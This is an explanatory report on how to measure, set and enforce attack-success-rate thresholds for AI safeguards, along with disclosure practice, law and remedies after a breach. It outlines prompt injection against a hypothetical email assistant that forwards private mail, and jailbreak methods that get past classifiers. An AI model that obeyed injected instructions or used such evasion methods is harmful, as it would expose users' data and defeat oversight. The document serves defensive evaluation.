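A larger test doesn't correct for a judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but miscounts 3% of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts it will on average count 9 of the 10 real successes and about 30 of the 990 failures, for a measured ASR of 3.9%. Even if no attack worked, the measured ASR would be 3%. When the true ASR is low, there are so many more failures than successes that even a small miscount rate can add more false successes than there are real ones.

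If the operator knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

true ASR = (measured ASR − miscount rate) ÷ (recognition rate − miscount rate)

In the example, (3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) recovers the true rate of 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The operator estimates the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. The formula works only if the judge is more likely to mark a successful attack as a success than a failed one. Lee and colleagues set any confidence interval bound below 0% to zero.

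Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test. For the judge in the example, with 1,000 attempts and 500 labelled failures, the margin is about 2.2 points either way. With unlimited labels it would still be about 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 for a perfect judge. The correction removes the bias, but the margin is too wide to tell whether this assistant is above or below 1%. A better approach would be for people to check every response the judge counts as a success, about 39 in 1,000. This would remove the miscounted failures, so the judge's only remaining errors would be the 10% of successes it missed.

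The formula can give impossible results when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

#### How accurate automated judges are

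*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in the first set and 95.2% in the second, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. The second set's figures imply that it recognised about 92% of successful attacks. At the second set's error rates, a true ASR of 1% would be measured as about 4.8%.

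Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. The JailbreakBench judge was right on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. A judge that called every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes. Mu points out that each set came from a team that had designed one of the six judges, though JADES did best on both.

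*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, found that four common judges did little better than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels of responses from four models under five kinds of attack. For one model, the Best-of-N attack had the highest measured ASR but the lowest after correcting for responses wrongly counted as successes. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to count a failure as a success. Agreement between judges didn't reliably indicate a correct label, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong one.

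The results differ partly because the researchers chose responses differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already counted as successes, which left out most of the easy refusals. A HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of responses in Mu's first set, but on as few as 45% for one combination of model and attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The latter paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. If the counts are right, about four in five of the successes reported by the original judge were false.

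Judges that miss successful attacks can hide a breach. The judges that Timm and colleagues used missed almost a quarter of successes in a sample of 600 labelled responses. If their error rates were the same throughout the tests, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would appear to work on about 58%, below the researchers' 75% threshold. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%.

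In biology, their judges missed a third of the successes in the sample, so a jailbreak that worked on every request would on average appear to work on 67%. This may partly explain why they found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four main models, but it can't fully explain it, since experts had found ten in an older Grok model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected most of the plain biology requests before generating any answer.

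Timm and colleagues balanced two-thirds of their labelled sample between responses the judges had counted as successes and responses they had counted as failures. In a real test, most responses may be counted as failures, and the judges could then miss a larger share of the successes than they did in the sample. The human labels can also be wrong. Reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts relabelled the 84 cases where people and judges had disagreed, and they sided with the judges in 18. They didn't recheck the cases where both had agreed, so any shared mistakes remain.

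#### Reusing the correction

Human labels are expensive, so measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later model saves money. Lee and colleagues show that this works, even if the mix of responses changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is really a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the case where the errors also depend on the model.

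Fiedler measures a judge's quality as its recognition rate minus its miscount rate. The correction divides by this difference, so the smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the worse one appear better, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. An operator should therefore label a fresh sample after each substantial model update, especially if the new model refuses requests in a different style.

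The operator also has to account for the judge's errors and the similarity between attacks together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when comparing reviews of scientific papers. It resamples whole papers 10,000 times, drawing new values for the judge's error rates each time, and applies the correction. The same method would work with attack techniques in place of papers, but it also assumes that the judge's error rates are constant across the test.

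### Testing again and again

Even with a perfect judge, regular testing eventually produces false alarms. If a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93%. After several false alarms, people may stop taking the threshold seriously and could dismiss a real breach.

The operator can reduce false alarms by running a confirmatory test with new documents after each failure and declaring a breach only if the system fails both tests. The monthly chance of a false alarm then drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the yearly chance from 46% to about 3%. However, requiring two failures also misses more real breaches. If each test detects a given breach 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. A larger confirmatory test reduces this loss.

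Retesting on new requests matters because some attacks pass the first test by luck. If each of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks had a true success rate of 20%, about 84 would still have passed the first stage of eight requests by chance. Most likely none of those would have passed the second stage, which used 24 new requests.

Waiting for confirmation could be dangerous with the email assistant, since a thief can empty a mailbox in seconds. The operator can switch off automatic sending after the first failed test, as the rule already requires, and test the assistant on 3,000 new documents the same day. Sending resumes if the assistant passes, and the 14-day repair period applies if it fails. A false alarm would then leave customers without automatic sending for a day.

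The plan must also limit the number of retests. An assistant with a true ASR of 1.5% passes the weekly test about 12% of the time. If the operator may repeat the test up to five times and keep the best result, the chance of passing rises to 46%. The operator should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and count them all.

### When two rates can be compared

Operators also compare ASRs with each other, for example to decide whether a repair worked or which model to buy. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a comparison. The quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity (measurement validity). They compare failures of the first condition to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another, a mismatch that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

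Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison of two ways of jailbreaking a version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, which varies the settings that control the randomness of the model's output, and 31% for another method, which adds a specially constructed string of characters to the prompt. However, they generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and had a scoring model choose the most promising, while they generated only one with the other method. If each response had just a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would allow 392 tries for the other method too, using the intermediate strings it produces.

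They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at each setting. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with randomness. More randomness had lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and those small chances add up over many attempts. Most of the apparent effect of particular settings came from taking many samples.

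Measurement validity fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Jailbreaks that use strings of nonsense may also produce garbled replies that a judge counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

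A measured ASR can be compared with a limit only if both are based on the same test conditions. If the email assistant's operator adopted the 0.2% published for Claude Opus 5 as its limit, the assistant's 0.4% would not show that it is twice as vulnerable, because the attacks and the judge are different. To check a repair, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same documents, with the same number of attempts, and check the judge's errors on both. The operator also has to allow for chance. A drop from 8 successes to 4 in 1,000 halves the measured ASR, but if the true ASR had stayed at 0.6%, a difference at least that large would appear in about three of every ten pairs of independent tests.

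## Who sets the threshold and who can enforce it

When a test result is above the limit, someone has to declare a breach and make sure the required action happens. For the invented email assistant, that person is the head of security. It could instead be the product team, the board, a business customer, an outside tester or a regulator. They differ in how much of the system they can see and whom they can force to act.

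| Holder | Can see | Can decide | Can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Settings, tests, customer complaints | Everyday changes to the product | Its own engineers |
| Safety or security team | Test results and logs | Whether a result is a breach, if the rule gives it that task | A restriction, if leadership has delegated the power |
| Leadership or board committee | What staff report to it | The limit, and any exception to it | Everyone in the company |
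| Business that deploys another company's model | Its own logs and tests, little of the model's training | What the model may do in its product | Its own staff, and the developer only through a contract |
| Industry body | What members share | Common definitions and ratings | Little beyond its membership terms |
| Independent tester | Whatever the developer gives it access to | Its own findings | Nothing directly, though it may be able to publish |
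| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Whether a company has broken a legal duty | Reports, fines and sometimes a suspension |

### Inside the company

The product team knows the system best and has the most to lose from a restriction. Suppose the reviewers of the assistant's weekly test count 14 successful attacks, and the product team argues that four of them shouldn't count because the forwarded text contained nothing private. Excluding those four would lower the count to 10, which is not a breach. Each objection may be reasonable, but nobody would have looked for objections if the count had been 7.

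The security team has less reason to explain results away, but it can switch off a feature only if someone senior has given it that authority in advance. It also shouldn't choose the limit alone. Tolerating one mail theft a month means deciding how much harm customers should bear for a convenient product, and the company's leadership should make that decision. But a board committee meets too rarely to handle a breach that needs a response within four hours. The invented company could have its board approve the limit and its head of security apply it, and let the chief executive overrule the head of security only in writing, with a copy to the board.

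### What the largest developers' frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers of such models make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer would probably have to show that attackers can't reliably jailbreak the safeguards for long. The policy doesn't set an attack success rate, number of attempts or number of hours for showing this.

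The recommendation is for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. It makes a firmer promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to block requests for help with such weapons. This comes closer to a threshold, since someone could run the same attacks against the old and new filters and compare their success rates. But the policy doesn't specify which attacks to use or how large a difference would matter.

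Anthropic's experts write their assessment in a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when a major part of the case is that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

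A new Risk Report is due every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new jailbreak does not trigger this requirement. Anthropic must also report any noteworthy change it makes to a safeguard, generally in the next Risk Report. But an unchanged classifier can become less effective because attackers have found new methods. In that case the policy might not require a new public judgement for up to six months, although Anthropic can act sooner.

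Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company accepts risks, responds to incidents and allocates responsibility.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. The second condition is relevant to products like the email assistant, because a hidden instruction can do much more damage once a model has access to a mailbox.

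Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is based on capability thresholds. Under version 3.0, published in September 2025, staff had to write a safety case for any model that reached a threshold, and a corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. New red-team results or a revised view of the threat could lead Google to update the safety case afterwards.

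None of these standards includes an attack success rate. The people who sign off have to decide for themselves how many successful attacks are too many, and an outsider who disagrees has no figure to hold them to.

### Why developers prefer judgement to a number

Anthropic explains its reasons in the policy's changelog. In 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or turn out stricter than the danger warranted, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. By 2026 it had concluded that even a fixed list of safeguards for future models was "overly rigid", and that it was better to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

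These are good reasons not to fix one test for years, but a company can change its attack set every month and still keep a limit. The board would then approve the limit and the rules for changing the test, without having to approve every document in the test. Anthropic also acknowledges the main drawback of its approach, which is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

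Anthropic's second reason is that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what others do. This argument has some force when the alternative is to halt a model's development for months, but much less when the remedy is to restrict one product feature for a few days, because a competitor gains little from that.

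A company can also find its own number inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year of its policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended and used the extra time to improve the tests. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The change may have been sensible, and because the old deadline was precise, outsiders can see that the company missed it and then relaxed it.

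### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria for how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs that process. It gives supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

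Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median but still well short of the full standard.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. This weakness matters for attack-success thresholds because Stelling and colleagues think a company should base its limits on its risk tolerance. After setting the tolerance, the company chooses a risk indicator, which measures how large the danger is, and a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator has to reach a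 matching one, and if it can't, the company pauses.

In this scheme, the invented email assistant's tolerance is one theft a month, its risk indicator is the number of attacks, and its control indicator is the ASR. The ASR limit has to fall as attacks increase. Without the tolerance, nobody could say whether a given limit was too strict or too lax.

Governance had the widest gap between best and usual practice, with a combined best score of 75% and a median of 20%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and only three other companies scored above zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

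Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did, so a company with a vague document may still test its products well. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that some scores were subjective. They think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study predates the 2026 revisions, so Anthropic's 34% applies to an earlier version of its policy.

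Outside opinion on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praised the Risk Reports for improving transparency but noted that they "largely rely on self-reporting". It argued that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

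### When developers grade their own failures

A company that decides which attacks count as successful controls its own attack success rate. If it underrates a jailbreak, it avoids paying for a repair and can keep advertising how well its model withstood testing.

Anthropic provides a fairly open example of self-grading. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Outsiders know what evidence to ask for because the goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, but Anthropic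 wrote the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

Outsiders who find a jailbreak usually have much less information. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that, in their experience, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies ran bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers had to apply to join. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the company graded their findings against criteria that participants could not see.

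The NDAs did not expire when the company fixed the problem. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's covered all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant could warn a second developer whose model had the same weakness. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a weapons jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. They object to secrecy that continues after the fix and keeps governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond.

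Other companies offered less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, found that companies listened but disputed the severity of its findings and decided for themselves when to fix the problems.

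Fear of lawsuits may be one reason some companies don't acknowledge reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report leaves less of a written record. Understaffed safety teams could also explain some of the silence.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme for a different reason. It says that fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe or report a legal problem, but gets no promise of action and has nowhere to describe the jailbreak that produced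 it.

Both sides may be right about repairs. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, but no developer has found a way to stop all jailbreaks. Even if a full repair takes years, a company can acknowledge a report, rate it and restrict the affected feature within days. Google's argument therefore supports not promising quick fixes, but it is a weak argument for having no channel for reports.

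Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 shows that looser terms are possible, though it covers only cyber jailbreaks and pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because the government had suspended the model, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones.

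They want every developer to publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent specialist. If the company overruled the specialist, its leadership would have to sign the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics. Under a rule like this, someone outside the product team would decide the final count for the email assistant's four disputed successes, and any override would be visible.

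In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, alert all affected developers and governments at the same time, and publish how long each repair took. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. The prospect of publication pushes software companies to repair flaws faster. That pressure would be weaker for a weapons jailbreak, because publishing the details before a repair would endanger the public. The organisation could safely announce only that an unrepaired jailbreak existed.

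### Companies that deploy someone else's model

Many businesses build products on a model they rent from a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. For attack-success thresholds, this means that each company should set the thresholds for the parts of the system it can change.

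Suppose the invented company rents the model behind its email assistant. The developer updates the model, and in the next weekly test the number of successful attacks rises from 4 to 13. The company can switch off automatic sending within minutes without asking anyone, but it can't retrain the model and may not know what the developer changed. The developer can see an attack spreading across many customers, but it doesn't know which of them have let the model send mail on its own.

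The developer therefore can't set the assistant's limit, because the harm depends on permissions that only the deployer controls. Nor can the deployer rely on the developer's sign-off, which covers the model and not this particular product. The deployer needs its own threshold, and a contract that gives it what it can't obtain by itself:

- notice before each update, and the right to stay on the old version until tests are complete
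- prompt warning of jailbreaks or injection attacks that affect its product
- a named contact for reports, with a deadline for a reply
- permission to attack the model for testing, which a developer's usage policy might otherwise forbid

The second item matters because the NDAs may bar a researcher who reports a flaw through a bug bounty from telling the businesses that use the model, in which case only the developer can warn them. A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of these terms, but it can still restrict its own product or move to another model. It should design the product so that it can do either at short notice.

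### Independent testers and industry bodies

Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security. Independent testers can help check these claims if a developer gives them access, but they rarely have any power over what the developer does next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models for three years, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI wants to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

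Anthropic's external reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. They have 30 days to comment and might not receive the report until after the chief executive has approved it, so their criticism can come too late to affect the decision. A review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and its public version omits important information. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

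Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work inside Anthropic, and he proposes that legislation require such evaluators. An evaluator in that position could see a bad test result the day it came in and notice if someone later reclassified successful attacks. To enforce a threshold, the evaluator would also need the right to report a breach to someone who can act on it.

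Industry bodies can make thresholds easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about safeguards and has drafted a common severity rating for cyber jailbreaks, though Ferreira reports that the Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. The rating would apply to the members' own products, so they share an interest in a workable standard but also in one that seldom forces any of them to withdraw a model.

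### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice. The passage METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code bases these tiers on a model's capabilities and lets companies add other measures, which could include an attack success rate but don't have to.

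The code also requires safeguards robust enough against deliberate attack, including jailbreaks, but leaves it to the provider to show how robust is enough. The same EU rules include a duty to reconsider reports every six months, which OpenAI has accepted for its most capable models. After a serious incident, a signatory has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the type of harm.

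Neither California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) nor New York's RAISE Act sets an attack-success-rate threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

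SB 53 may discourage developers from setting their own attack-success-rate (ASR) thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a developer commits to restricting a model at an ASR above 1% and then ignores a result of 1.8%, a regulator has a simple case, whereas a commitment only to "appropriate" safeguards would require the regulator to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate. A law could reduce the incentive to make vague commitments by requiring every developer to state a measurable limit and the test used to measure it.

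Following the legal texts doesn't guarantee a good threshold either. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the EU code, with some material from SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

US federal law could go further. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, described a draft bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

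The numbers in the draft measure harm. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To use an ASR in such a case, an evaluator would have to show how a given rate leads to that much harm, and the inputs for that estimate are very uncertain.

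The bill would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. Compared with the order that took Fable 5 offline, the bill's procedure would give a developer a defined standard and a hearing before a judge. It would also be slower, which could matter if attackers were already using the jailbreak.

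## What happens after a breach

Once someone declares a breach, the operator has to confirm the finding, contain the harm, choose a remedy, retest and close the case. Suppose 16 of 1,000 documents in one weekly test make the hypothetical email assistant send private mail to a stranger. Twelve of the 16 use the same technique, which is new to the operator.

### Confirming and containing

The assistant's rule requires the operator to switch off automatic sending before it finishes confirming the finding. If a restriction could itself hurt people, an operator should confirm the finding first.

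To confirm the finding, staff rerun the 16 documents and save each one with the assistant's output, the model version and the classifier settings. Engineers will later use the saved cases to check the repair, so the cases need to be clear. With a borderline answer, it is hard to tell whether a repair has removed the behaviour. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of jailbreak failures for testing repairs made inside a model, includes only clearly harmful requests that the model answered with usable help.

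Staff also search the sent-mail log for the same pattern. If they find it, customers have already lost mail, and repairing the classifier won't recover it. The operator then has to find out which mailboxes the thief reached and warn their owners.

### Remedies and their costs

The times in this table are rough estimates. All except those for retraining depend on the operator having built and tested the necessary controls before the breach.

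| Remedy | How it works | Time to apply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retune a classifier | Block documents or requests at a lower suspicion score | Minutes, plus checks | More false positives |
| Retrain a classifier | Train it on examples of the new attack | A day to several weeks | Staff time, computing and possible new errors |
| Use a weaker model | A less capable model answers flagged requests | Minutes | Worse answers to harmless requests |
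| Require approval | A person confirms each risky action | Minutes | Users' time |
| Ban accounts | Shut out people who attack the system | Minutes per account | Mistaken bans, and attackers who return |
| Restrict access | Serve only verified customers | Hours to days | Identity checks and lost customers |
| Disable a feature | Remove one permission for everyone | Minutes | Every user loses the feature |
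| Return to an earlier version | Send traffic to the previous release | Minutes | Lost improvements, and old flaws return |
| Withdraw the system | Stop serving it | Minutes to hours | Every user loses the product |

Switching to a weaker model helps if the danger lies in what the stronger one can do. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 answers instead because it can give a malicious user less help, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With the email assistant, the danger is that it obeys a hidden instruction, and a weaker model may do so more often. For example, Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection less well than the newer Opus 5 in the tests that Schneier quotes.

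Operators should tell users when a safeguard has changed the answer, so that users can report mistakes. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. It later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Approval works only if the user can see what is wrong. A prompt that shows the new recipient and the text to be sent is more useful than one that only asks "Send this message?" Even a good prompt becomes less effective if it appears so often that people stop reading it.

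Bans work well for chatbots because the attacker usually owns the account. With the email assistant, a ban would usually punish the victim, but the operator can still block the sender and close any accounts attackers use for practice. Restricting access for only some customers requires a reliable way to tell them apart. Without one, the operator may have to withdraw access from everyone, as happened when Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality.

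Rolling back to an earlier version helps if an update caused the breach. The operator can check by running the 16 documents on the previous release. If they succeed there too, the attackers have probably improved and rolling back would not help. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) write that Cisco can roll back at any time because it never edits a released set of safeguards. It installs each new version beside the old one and moves customers across gradually.

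Withdrawal is the last resort, and the rule should already name the person who can order it.

### Retuning and redesigning a classifier

A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks it if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's filters, researchers tried many pairs of cut-offs for two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed false-positive limits. The final system refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more computing than the unprotected model.

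An operator that has already reached its false-positive limit needs a better classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the original design by scattering a request through harmless text or by disguising the reply so that it looked innocent without the question. Anthropic's newer classifier therefore reads the question and reply together. To save computing, a very lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the more compute-intensive classifier.

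Red-teamers tested four versions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
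| Question and reply read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with the cheap check | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final version would add less than 1%. The evidence that the final version refuses less is weaker, because Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original paper, although the older design's rate was only 0.073% in their own comparison.

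The evidence that the final version is more robust is also weaker than it looks. Even if it had the same vulnerability rate as the older design, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing, although experts working outside the bounty programme had found some for the two-stage version. In a separate test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, the low-compute check alone had an ASR of about 1.4%, but those attackers couldn't adapt to the new defence.

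The two papers appeared a year apart, so a redesign like this is unlikely to be ready in time to end an incident.

### Repairing from a few examples

A faster approach is to train the existing classifier on the new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples this needs. Each defence got one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods, and a language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method. The best defence was an input classifier retrained on the imitations and harmless requests.

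The retrained classifier cut the ASR more than 240-fold for new attacks that used the same methods, and more than 15-fold for variants it had not been trained on. For an attack with an ASR of 24%, reductions of that size would leave 0.1% for the original method and 1.6% for the variants. The email assistant's operator could therefore see an almost perfect result on the reported attack while a variant still exceeded the 1% limit.

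The imitations contributed much of the benefit. The retrained classifier's average ASR across both kinds of test was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full number. Peng and colleagues also tried simple text patterns, which worked well against the original methods but lost more of their effect on variants. They warn that fast repair may be inadequate if a single malicious output can do great harm.

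*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested repeated repairs by updating one classifier for ten attacks in turn, and found that the classifier still recognised the earlier ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used on a live product since April 2026. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, AI agents write about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the classifier. Half the samples are harmless, including some that closely resemble the threat. For gambling, these include requests for material that discourages it.

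An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The vendor reported these results itself. The agents start work only after staff have confirmed the threat, so the total time from the first attack is probably longer.

Even a one-day repair can be too slow without containment. If an attacker sent the hypothetical assistant 1,000 documents a day and 90% of them worked, 600 to 900 thefts would occur during a repair of 16 to 24 hours.

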